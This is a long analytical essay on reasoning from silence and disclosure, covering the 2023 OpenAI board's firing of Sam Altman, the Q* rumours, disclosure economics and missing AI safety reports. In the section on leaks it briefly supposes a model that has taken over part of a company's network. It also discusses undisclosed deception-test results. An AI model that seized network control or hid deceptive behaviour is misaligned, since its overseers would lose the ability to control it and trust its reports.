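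Late on Thursday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk replied that something had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire Sam" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). Neither man offered evidence. Musk had co-founded OpenAI but left years earlier, and he now owned a competitor. Andreessen's question assumes that Sutskever acted because of something he saw. It also leaves out the other three directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, none of whom worked in OpenAI's laboratories.

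For the theory to be right, three things had to be true. Suppose a reader thought it 90 percent likely that Q* was a real project, 50 percent likely that the board had received a warning about it if it was real, and 30 percent likely that the warning was the main reason for the firing if the board had received one. The theory then had a 13.5 percent chance of being true. Learning for certain that the project existed would raise that only to 15 percent, because the other two estimates would stay the same.

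The staff's letter was some evidence against the more dramatic versions of the story. Hundreds of employees would hardly have demanded Altman's return if they had known of a discovery that threatened humanity and believed he was rushing to sell it. A dozen researchers could still have known such a secret. The letter was poor evidence on whether Altman had been honest with the board, since most employees had never seen him deal with the directors. Employees also had other reasons to sign. The firing had put at risk a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

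### What the people involved said later

In March 2024, OpenAI published the first long account of the firing, a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the directors had acted because of "a breakdown in trust" with Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the board's brief statement in November had accurately described its reasons. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

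This summary warrants caution because OpenAI's new board wanted to keep Altman, one of its committees had commissioned the review, and the company never released a full written report. But Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats and had good reason to correct a false account, did not reply that the real issue had been a dangerous model. "As we told the investigators," they wrote in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." The two sides largely agreed on what the dispute had been about, even though they disagreed on whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

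Toner gave examples in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She also said two executives had complained to the board of psychological abuse and provided screenshots to support their account of him.

Sutskever testified for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had sent the other three directors a 52-page memo about Altman, which began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo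 came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled. It may be longer than the memo he testified about because it included other people's material or his separate memo about Brockman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation, which also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years earlier and co-founded Anthropic. Some directors had taken the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted in a job with so much influence over humanity's future.

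The lawsuit came to trial in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that there was no single cause for the removal and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies and "repeated crisis events", and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

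Altman rejected this description of him. He criticised how the board had removed him and spoke of "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

These critics' views of Altman depended partly on one another. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the directors relied partly on Sutskever, whose approach to Toner was the starting point for the decision. If Murati had misjudged Altman, part of what the others believed would have been wrong too. But the directors also knew firsthand, without relying on anyone's screenshots, what Altman had told them about ChatGPT and the start-up fund.

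The witnesses also had interests at stake. Murati and Sutskever had founded AI companies, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Altman was defending his job. But Sutskever also had financial reasons to favor OpenAI, because he still had a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

### How the explanations fared

| Explanation | Evidence in November 2023 | Later evidence | As a reason for the firing |
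|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | The board's own statement | The memo, the review, and testimony from directors and executives | Well supported, though Altman denies deceiving the board |
| Safety dispute | The board's purpose, and divisions among the staff | Complaints about what Altman said on safety procedures | Partly right |
| Commercial strategy | New products, and fundraising for chips | Directors' doubts about their control of the business | Probably a source of distrust, but not the main reason |
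| Capability breakthrough | Reuters' two sources, against The Verge's one | A real project, but other reasons from the review and the directors | Probably wrong |

The evidence is much better on what the directors believed than on whether they were right. They fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, according to a memo from before the firing, their later testimony, and a review commissioned by their successors. Whether he lied is harder for an outsider to judge, because his denial has to be weighed against complaints that are partly second-hand. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a board that came to distrust Altman and then failed to persuade the executives and employees that he should go.

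The safety explanation is the hardest to assess. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, while Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. Both can be true, because a board can object to a chief executive who misleads people about whether anyone has checked a model, even if it has no particular fear of the model itself.

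The allegations about GPT-4 Turbo, the model that Altman announced shortly before his dismissal, concerned misconduct over a safety rule, and outsiders could not have inferred from them that the model was dangerous. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the internal board that reviewed new models for safety. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that board. Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, replied that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyer's facts were true, which was for the trial to settle.

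Concern about AI's dangers probably also made the directors less willing to tolerate a chief executive they distrusted. McCauley testified that they had growing doubts about their oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also recalled talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Directors who saw OpenAI as an ordinary business would have found neither outcome acceptable.

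Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. That shift may also have made directors more suspicious when they learned about a release late or found an undisclosed interest in a fund. But the review ruled out the company's finances and the pace of its work as reasons for removing Altman, and the board's complaints, as Toner summarized them, were about honesty and oversight.

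In November 2023, an outsider would have done best to take the board's statement at face value. People were also right to infer that the directors knew things the public didn't. Those things were about how Altman had behaved towards colleagues and the board, and it was a mistake to assume that they must be about an AI system.

### What Q* turned out to be

In November 2023, two people familiar with Q* confirmed that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematical problems, but they doubted that it was a breakthrough to fear. An OpenAI spokesperson said that researchers' concerns had not prompted the board to remove Altman.

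Q* later became known as Strawberry, according to leaks described in Kris Yotam's wiki. OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 on September 12, 2024, less than ten months after the Reuters report. Metz (2024) confirmed the name Strawberry in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*. The evidence that Q* became Strawberry comes from the leaks, but it fits what the sources said in 2023. Unlike earlier ChatGPT models, o1 spends time working through a problem before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics, science and programming.

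Reuters' sources were therefore right that OpenAI had made an important advance in mathematical reasoning. The researchers who reportedly wrote the letter may have been right to worry about where it would lead, because later models that reason this way can do far more than o1. But o1 was safe enough for OpenAI to release in ChatGPT, and nothing in the later testimony suggests that it was the reason for Altman's dismissal.

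Sutskever's role in the project makes the famous question seem odd. He helped lead the work that produced o1, according to Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, so he very probably had seen early results. Andreessen was right to suppose that Sutskever knew about something remarkable that the public did not. But Sutskever had helped to build it, and after he left OpenAI in May 2024, he founded a company to pursue his own research idea. People who have been frightened away from their work by a discovery don't usually do that.

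Sutskever was a director and probably knew about Q* from the inside, so it is also unlikely that Altman was dismissed for hiding the project from the board. Toner's examples of withheld information were ChatGPT's release and the start-up fund.

### Why the firing was so sudden

Much of the speculation came from the timing. Altman spoke of a recent advance on Thursday and lost his job on Friday, so it was natural to look for a cause from that week or shortly before.

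Sutskever gave a different explanation in his testimony. By November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he began well before the advance that Altman placed in "the last couple of weeks". He did not have the votes, and he said he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That changed in 2023, when Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd resigned from the board in quick succession, for what Sutskever remembered as "different reasons". Their departures left a board on which four votes were enough to remove Altman.

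An outsider who had read Fahlenbrach and colleagues might have noticed three directors leaving OpenAI's board within a year and expected trouble. Trouble followed, but there is no sign that the three had seen it coming. Their departures made Altman's firing possible, so they probably helped cause the trouble rather than predict it. In the American companies that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied, departures mostly predicted trouble without causing it.

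The secrecy had an ordinary explanation too. Directors who plan to remove a chief executive will usually hide the plan from him, whatever their reasons, because he might win over directors whose votes they need. From outside, the decision will look sudden whether it took a day or a year. Suppose a board acting over a frightening discovery would give no warning 95 percent of the time, and a board acting over a long quarrel would give no warning 80 percent of the time. The surprise then favors the discovery by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, and a reader who gave the discovery a 10 percent chance beforehand should raise that to less than 12 percent.

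The board's refusal to explain itself also had more than one possible explanation. The directors could have feared publicising a dangerous capability, but they could also have been protecting Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Their evidence consisted largely of private messages she had supplied, and she could have lost the staff's trust if they had found out. Inexperience contributed too. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the directors were new to "board matters", and he had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way. A more experienced board might have prepared an explanation for them. Outsiders who assumed that such a drastic decision had been carefully planned overestimated the directors.

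### Google DeepMind in August 2026

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and longtime head of Google DeepMind, took on a different role in August 2026. Four senior people, including Jeff Dean, left to found a company called Discovery Loop. The announcement named only two of the four.

Outsiders can check the explanation for the four departures, because the new company exists. The four left to carry out a shared plan, so their departures count as one piece of evidence rather than four. That evidence is weak, because people start companies for many reasons unrelated to a secret.

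The change in Hassabis's role is harder to interpret. It came in the same month as the departures, so he could have lost an argument about DeepMind's direction and his colleagues could have left over it. The departures could also have forced Google to reorganise, or Google could have planned to reorganise anyway and the four chose that moment to go. These explanations would look much the same from outside. For three years, DeepMind had also been gaining fewer and fewer people for each one it lost, so neither a reshuffle nor a group of departures needed a new and secret cause. The known facts support the reading that senior people saw better opportunities elsewhere. They are compatible with a quarrel over strategy, but they do little to support the idea that anyone at DeepMind had seen something frightening.

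The two missing names are also weak evidence. Google may have wanted the loss to look smaller, but companies also tend to name only the most senior people who leave, or those whose plans are already settled. But the omission shows how easily outsiders can miscount, because anyone who relied on the announcement would have counted two departures and needed Discovery Loop's list of founders to find the other two.

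## When silence is evidence

OpenAI's directors gave no details for months after they removed Sam Altman, and many people took their silence as a sign that the real reason was frightening. Historians call this an argument from silence, which means inferring that a claim is true or false because someone who could be expected to speak has not. Everyone relies on such arguments despite their poor reputation. For example, a colleague who says that Canada has declared war on the United States is almost certainly mistaken if no newspaper has mentioned it.

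The argument from silence assumes that if a claim were true, someone would know, that person would say so, and we would hear about it. If all three assumptions are very likely to hold, silence is strong evidence that the claim is false.

### Multiplying the premises

The philosopher Timothy McGrew turned these premises into probabilities in *The Argument from Silence* (2014). He was thinking of historians, who often have to decide whether an event happened when an author who might have mentioned it did not. Call the event H and the surviving record of it E. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, gives McGrew's formula:

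P(E|H) ≈ P(N|H) × P(R|H&N) × P(S|H&N&R)

N means that the author noticed the event, R that he recorded it, and S that the record survived and historians know of it. Suppose a historian thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not, and is sure that nobody would have invented it. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, a real event would have had a 73 percent chance of leaving a record, and finding none raises her belief that it never happened from 50 to 79 percent. If each is 0.67, she could reasonably answer "probably" to all three of McGrew's questions, but her argument would still be weak, because the chance of a record is only 30 percent and finding none raises her belief only to 59 percent.

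Silence is even weaker evidence when the information has to pass through more people. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who wrote about Papias's work some two centuries later without mentioning that Papias knew them. Milstead points out that this argument takes six estimates instead of three, because Papias had to notice, record and pass on the fact, and then Eusebius had to do the same. If all six are 0.95, the silence raises a belief from 50 to 79 percent, but if all six are 0.6, it raises it only to 51 percent. Newspaper readers are usually in Cassels's position. An employee has to learn of an incident and tell a journalist, who has to confirm and publish it, and then the reader has to see the article.

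The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied the everyday version in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists his conditions for reasoning this way reliably. A source must cover the subject, be good at finding and publishing such facts, and have had enough time to do so. The reader must have come across no report, and must be someone who would have come across one if it existed. McGrew's formula does not treat time separately, but it matters a great deal for AI companies, where an incident may be only a week old.

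In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg gave an example of how inferring from silence can go wrong. When he told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades, the friend denied it, because he thought he would have heard. But the news he followed had given the subject little coverage. By contrast, he would surely have heard if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* describes a hypothetical white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. He doesn't believe it because his newspaper has never reported it, and he wrongly assumes that the newspaper covers racial injustice reliably.

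Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) show in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that when a source covers a subject well enough, having no good evidence for a claim from that source is good evidence against the claim. Some people reject all such reasoning with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but the slogan is right only where nobody has looked properly, or where those who looked would not have told us. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used it against critics of the Iraq war when nobody had found weapons of mass destruction, and Pedersen and Kallestrup think he was wrong to do so.

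### Two silences in 1942

So far we have treated silence as evidence that nothing happened. It can also be evidence that someone is hiding something, and two men drew that conclusion in the same year.

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign scientific journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, only a few years earlier, and Flyorov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

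He was right. In November 1940 Peter Blackett, a scientific adviser to the British government, had written a letter to accompany four papers on uranium fission being sent to the Royal Society. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes him as explaining that "owing to the necessity of secrecy, they couldn't be published". Blackett added that he had forgotten about the papers for some months.

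On February 21, 1942, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified before a congressional committee that was considering whether to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Neither the FBI nor the military had found any sabotage, but Warren dismissed this as immaterial, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021). He said many people took the absence of sabotage to mean that nobody had planned any. He called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him, "more than perhaps any other factor", that the sabotage was timed for later, as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been (quoted in Masaoka, *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942*). The government went on to remove and confine about 120,000 people. It later conceded that it had no evidence of actual sabotage or espionage by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast, according to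 a National Park Service history.

Both men inferred a secret plan from something that had not appeared. The second premise, that people with nothing to hide would have spoken, held only for the physicists. Physicists who were free to publish would have kept publishing about the most exciting subject in their field, so the complete absence of papers was surprising. Warren saw no sabotage, which is what he should have expected if Japanese Americans had no plans for it.

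Suppose Flyorov began with a 20 percent suspicion of a secret programme. If the papers had a 90 percent chance of disappearing with such a programme and a 10 percent chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 9 and his belief rises to 69 percent. Suppose Warren also began with a 20 percent suspicion that people were planning sabotage. If saboteurs had a 70 percent chance of waiting this long, and people planning no sabotage were certain to commit none, the ratio is 0.7 and his belief should have fallen to 15 percent. Even if he was sure that saboteurs would wait, the ratio would be 1 and his belief should have stayed at 20 percent. By conservation of expected evidence, quiet could raise his suspicion only if an act of sabotage would have lowered it.

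Warren had other grounds for suspicion. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, he presented maps showing Japanese farms beside airfields, power lines and oil fields, though he admitted that many of the farmers were undoubtedly there by coincidence. Members of Congress also had a false picture of what had happened in Hawaii. According to the National Park Service history, this was a large part of why they thought saboteurs were waiting for a raid or an invasion. Such beliefs could explain a strong initial suspicion, but not why a peaceful winter should strengthen it. Warren later wrote, in a passage quoted by VQR, that it had been wrong to react "without positive evidence of disloyalty".

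Flyorov had the journals in his hands, so the war had not stopped them from reaching him. If physicists had left their laboratories for other war work, articles should have thinned out on many subjects, not just on one. His inference was weaker on whether the silence meant a bomb programme or a precaution, since physicists who merely feared that Germany might build a bomb would also have stopped publishing. Stalin's government also did not depend on his letter. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how Soviet spies had reported large British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941.

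### Why silence should reveal the worst

Flyorov had to estimate how physicists with nothing to hide would behave. Economists have worked out how a company should behave when it can choose whether to publish a result. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by keeping quiet, because its audience will assume the worst.

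Suppose an AI company tests how safely a new model behaves. The score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Everyone knows the company has run the test. It can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't lie, and it wants outsiders to think as well of the model as possible.

If outsiders assume that every silent company has the average score of 50, all the companies with higher scores publish them. The companies still silent then have scores below 50, and their average is 25. Once outsiders understand this, a company with a score of 40 does better to publish than to be taken for a 25. After every company above 25 publishes, the average among the silent falls to 12.5, so companies above 12.5 publish, and so on down to zero. Even a company with a score of 3 publishes it, to avoid being taken for a company with a score of 0.

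Economists call this unravelling. It explains why diners are suspicious of a restaurant that displays no hygiene rating in a town where every restaurant has one. If it applied to AI companies, outsiders could rely on them to disclose without a law forcing them to.

Real companies often keep quiet, so some of the conditions must fail. For example, publishing may harm a company by giving rivals useful information. Suppose this harm is as bad as losing 10 points of reputation. The company will then publish only scores above 20, and outsiders will assume that companies that stay silent have an average score of 10. A company with a score of 18 would rather be taken for a 10 than publish and end up with the equivalent of 8. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions to METR's report.

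A company may also have more than one audience. A high score on a test of how much a model knows about making biological weapons could alarm a regulator and impress an investor. If outsiders don't know which audience the company is trying to please, they can't tell whether its silence means a high score or a low one. This problem is common in AI because many of the most worrying results are also impressive.

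### When there may be nothing to disclose

The condition most likely to fail is that everyone knows the company has a result. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when outsiders aren't sure it does. A company that never ran the test is also silent, and usually can't prove that it has nothing to publish, so a company with a bad score can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no score.

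Take the same test, but suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that a company has run it. The company will publish any score that is better than what outsiders assume about silent companies. Call that threshold t. Outsiders then assume an average over two kinds of silent company: those that never ran the test, whose models would have averaged 50, and those hiding a score below t. The threshold is stable when this average equals t itself. If p is the probability that the company has a result, the solution is

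t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

With p at 0.5, t is about 41. To check this, imagine 1,000 companies, of which 500 never ran the test. Another 207 ran it, scored below 41.4 and kept quiet, with an average score of 20.7. The average for all 707 silent companies is (500 × 50 + 207 × 20.7) ÷ 707, or 41.4. So an outsider who hears nothing should lower her estimate slightly, from 50 to 41.

| Chance that the company has a result | It publishes scores above | Average implied by silence | Silent companies that are hiding a score |
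|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Practically all |

Even a small doubt about whether the company has a result makes its silence much weaker evidence that it is hiding a bad one. When outsiders are 90 percent sure that the company ran the test, nearly a third of silent companies still have no result to hide.

The table also suggests an easy way to make silence more informative, which is to require companies to declare which tests they have run, even without the scores. This would move outsiders from the top of the table towards the bottom and, in this model, push companies with mediocre scores to publish them. An insider who resigns and says only that the company ran a certain test would have a similar effect. But a company that expects this might decide not to run a test if it could not hide the result without arousing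 suspicion, so a rule requiring companies to declare their tests works best alongside one requiring them to run the tests.

### How people read silence in practice

The theory assumes an audience that thinks carefully about why a company might keep quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Everyone knew that the sender had a number, so in theory senders should reveal every number except 1, and guessers should treat a blank report as a 1.

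Senders revealed high numbers, but withheld low ones more often than the theory predicts. Many guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when the report was blank, so hiding a low number could benefit the sender. Senders' beliefs about how guessers would respond were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses after a blank report withheld more often.

The guessers' mistake depended on how much feedback they had. They were too trusting when they did not repeatedly learn what the blank reports had concealed. People outside AI companies seldom find out what a missing test result was, so they get little practice in judging the next one. Their task is also harder than the guessers' was, since they may not know whether the company has a result at all. Some of what looks like gullibility about AI companies may therefore be reasonable doubt of the kind Dye described.

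People draw inferences from silence when they can see why someone would have wanted to speak. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a psychological study, considers how people commonly react when someone doesn't deny an unflattering claim. It proposes that silence often comes from a conflict between what a person would like others to believe and the need to be accurate. A politician accused of taking a bribe would want to deny it, so if he says nothing, people suspect that he can't deny it truthfully. The inference fails if the person has no wish to speak or has a rule against commenting on anything. If an AI company never comments on rumours, its silence about a particular one reveals little.

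The stock market provides a larger test. Directors and executives of American listed companies may trade their own company's shares but must report their trades publicly, so outsiders can see when they don't trade. In *The Sound of Silence*, Gao, Ma and colleagues reasoned that the law makes it safest for an executive who expects serious trouble to neither buy nor sell. If she sells shortly before bad news, she gives angry shareholders evidence for a lawsuit, and if she buys, she will lose money. An executive who expects no trouble can sell for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house, even though most people think that insiders who sell must expect bad news.

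Stevens News' *Listening to the Silence* describes a study of nearly 2,000 companies from 1990 to 2012 that fits this account. When insiders had made no trades for a year, their companies' shares returned 4.3 percent less over the following year than those of companies whose insiders had sold. The researchers found the same pattern with periods of one month and six months, and it was stronger at companies that faced a higher risk of lawsuits. They also tested the pattern using two changes in the law that altered this risk. When the risk was higher, the shares of companies with silent insiders again did significantly worse than others.

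An average gap of 4.3 percent over many companies is useful to an investor with a large portfolio, but one company's share price can easily move several times as much in a year for unrelated reasons. So silence from the executives of one company is weak evidence about that company. The study is more useful as a warning against guessing what people with a secret will do. An outsider who ignored the lawsuits would have expected worried executives to sell, and would have mistaken an absence of sales for a good sign. At a company that has just listed its shares, staff are usually barred from selling for some months, so an absence of sales during that time means nothing.

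### Late and missing safety reports

When AI companies release a new model, they commonly publish a safety report, often called a model card or system card, that describes the tests they ran and the results. The more reason outsiders had to expect a report, the more they can infer when it is missing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Outsiders had good reason to expect one, because in 2023 Google had joined other companies in a voluntary commitment at the White House to publish reports on all significant new models. Google called the release experimental and published a short model card about three weeks later, followed by a longer, more detailed technical report. In Google's assessment, the model stayed below every danger threshold in the company's safety framework, though it had passed an early-warning mark for hacking ability. In early April, an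 outsider could have correctly inferred from the dates alone that Google was not treating the report as a condition of release, but would have been wrong to infer that it was hiding a disaster.

A delay becomes stronger evidence as it grows, as Goldberg points out. Suppose a company with nothing to hide has a 50 percent chance of publishing its report on the day of release and a 95 percent chance of doing so within six weeks. For a company with a bad result, the chances are 20 and 60 percent. If the report is missing on the first day, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6, and a 10 percent suspicion of a bad result rises to 15 percent. If it is still missing after six weeks, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.05, or 8, and the same 10 percent suspicion rises to 47 percent. Most public complaints come in the first few days, when the silence is least informative.

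OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. Critics could object that the release was significant enough to require a report, but OpenAI's explanation was plausible because it did publish reports for its stronger models. The missing card was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding a result, and better evidence that it would decide for itself which models its promises covered.

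xAI's case is closer to Dye's theory. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later supported Coxon, publicly criticised xAI for releasing it with no documentation of safety testing. At that point outsiders could not tell whether xAI had bad results or had not run the tests. Then Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It was reassuring to hear that xAI had done some testing, but this also removed an innocent explanation for the silence, that no tests had been run. In the example of the test scored from 0 to 100, learning for certain that a company has a result lowers the score implied by silence from 41 to 0. The change in xAI's case should have been much smaller, since the company might have been slow or had little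 interest in publishing. It published a model card in August.

California's SB 53 has made some of these silences more telling. Since January 2026, it has required frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. A company that publishes nothing now risks a penalty, so outsiders have more reason to ask what it is avoiding. No comparable public report exists for models that only a company's own staff use. Outsiders have heard nothing about the test results of most internal models, and they would have heard nothing whether the results were good or bad.

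A single missing test can be more revealing than a missing report. Suppose a company reports results from the same deception test for three models in a row, then omits them for the fourth while reporting everything else. The company knows how to run the test and has been willing to publish the results, which rules out two of the usual excuses. As with Flyorov's journals, only one subject has gone missing. But companies also drop tests because new models get nearly everything right, or because someone has built a better test. An outsider can check whether other companies dropped the test at about the same time, and can ask this company whether it ran the test. If the company says it did but won't publish the score, that would justify much more suspicion than the gap did.

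Redactions are different because the company openly shows that it is withholding something. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, readers knew the evidence existed. They had two reasons not to assume the worst about it, as they should on the simplest version of the theory. Anthropic could plausibly have been protecting its research from rivals, and METR had seen the evidence and could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. If an outside evaluator knows the withheld facts and is free to object when the published version is misleading, there is a limit to how bad those facts can be.

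### Would someone have leaked it?

Outsiders also draw conclusions from employees' silence. They argue that if an AI company had covered up a serious accident, somebody would have told a journalist by now. McGrew's calculation applies here too, and the result depends mostly on how many people would have known about the accident and for how long.

Suppose 20 people know about an accident, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per month of making it public. If they decide independently, the chance that the accident stays secret is 0.995²⁰, or 90 percent, for a month and 30 percent for a year. If 500 people know, the chance that it stays secret for a month is 8 percent. Someone who initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an accident should barely lower that estimate after a quiet month if 20 people would know, but should lower it to about 3 percent after a quiet year. If 500 people would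 know, one quiet month should lower the estimate to below 1 percent.

Silence is decent evidence against a secret that a whole company would share, such as a model that every engineer uses and that has taken over part of the network, but poor evidence against a test result that one team saw last week. OpenAI's new training run stayed secret for eleven days, which is a short time. The unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which Daniel Kokotajlo disclosed in 2024, had stayed out of the news for more than a year, although people at two companies knew about it. Perhaps few of them thought it worth telling. A dramatic accident would probably leak faster than a breach of procedure, so silence about accidents of that kind deserves more weight.

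Employees don't decide independently, however. They sign the same contracts, get the same legal advice and often hold the same shares, so if one has a strong reason to keep quiet, the others probably do too. The calculation therefore underestimates the chance of a long silence after an accident, which makes silence less reassuring. Silence still isn't evidence of an accident, since employees would be just as quiet if there had been none.

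### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

For years Google's AI researchers published their best ideas, including, in 2017, the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that it had also become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their competitors.

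Flyorov could draw an inference from the missing physics papers because he had every reason to think that the norm of open publication was still in force. DeepMind's norm has changed, and outsiders know roughly how, so a gap in its publications is weaker evidence. Suppose one of its teams used to publish about one paper a month on a way of training models. If the old norm still held, six months with no paper would happen by chance only about once in 400 such periods, and an outsider would be right to look for an explanation. But she should now expect that gap if DeepMind considers the subject strategic, whether the team has made a breakthrough or has just carried on as before.

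She can still learn something by comparing subjects. If papers on one method stop while papers on related methods continue, DeepMind probably thinks the method is commercially valuable. After a year or more, a six-month embargo alone no longer explains the gap. The reviewers may have refused the papers, the team may have dropped the method because it didn't work, or its members may have left to found a company, a real possibility at DeepMind. None of these explanations requires a dangerous discovery, and she can't tell from the lack of papers alone whether the method failed or succeeded in secret.

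If DeepMind is reluctant to publish unflattering comparisons, as reported, then the ones it does publish are a selected sample, like the resignations that reach the news. Its failure to report a weakness in Gemini is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Outside researchers can test the public models and publish without DeepMind's permission, so it is stronger evidence when they look for a weakness and report finding none.

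## Contracts, share sales and laws that keep insiders quiet

An argument from silence works only if insiders would speak up about a problem. When a company punishes anyone who talks, whether or not there is a problem, outsiders can learn very little from insiders' silence.

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a company that outsiders think has a 10 percent chance of hiding a dangerous test result. If she is free to talk, she has a 30 percent chance of publicly criticising the company within a year when the result exists, and a 5 percent chance when it doesn't. If talking would cost her most of her savings, those chances drop to 2 percent and 0.2 percent. The likelihood ratios for a year of silence are:

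free to talk: 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74

under threat: 0.98 ÷ 0.998 = 0.98

Her silence lowers the suspicion to 7.6 percent if she is free to talk, but only to 9.8 percent if she is under threat. The gap grows as more researchers leave and stay quiet. If ten such researchers leave, decide independently whether to speak and all stay quiet, the suspicion falls to 0.5 percent when they are free to talk and to 8.5 percent when they are under threat.

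The threat also makes the rare person who speaks anyway more convincing. With these numbers, public criticism has a likelihood ratio of 6 if the person is free to talk and 10 if they are not. It would raise the same 10 percent suspicion to 40 percent in the first case and 53 percent in the second.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that bound them for life. It included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and it forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose her vested shares. (Strictly speaking, OpenAI's staff held units that entitled them to part of its profits.)

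People who quit a company ordinarily lose their unvested shares. OpenAI went much further by threatening to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned. It could also pressure them without cancelling anything. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could usually sell their shares only when it arranged a sale to investors. Its documents let it decide who could take part, so it could leave someone holding very valuable shares with no way to sell them.

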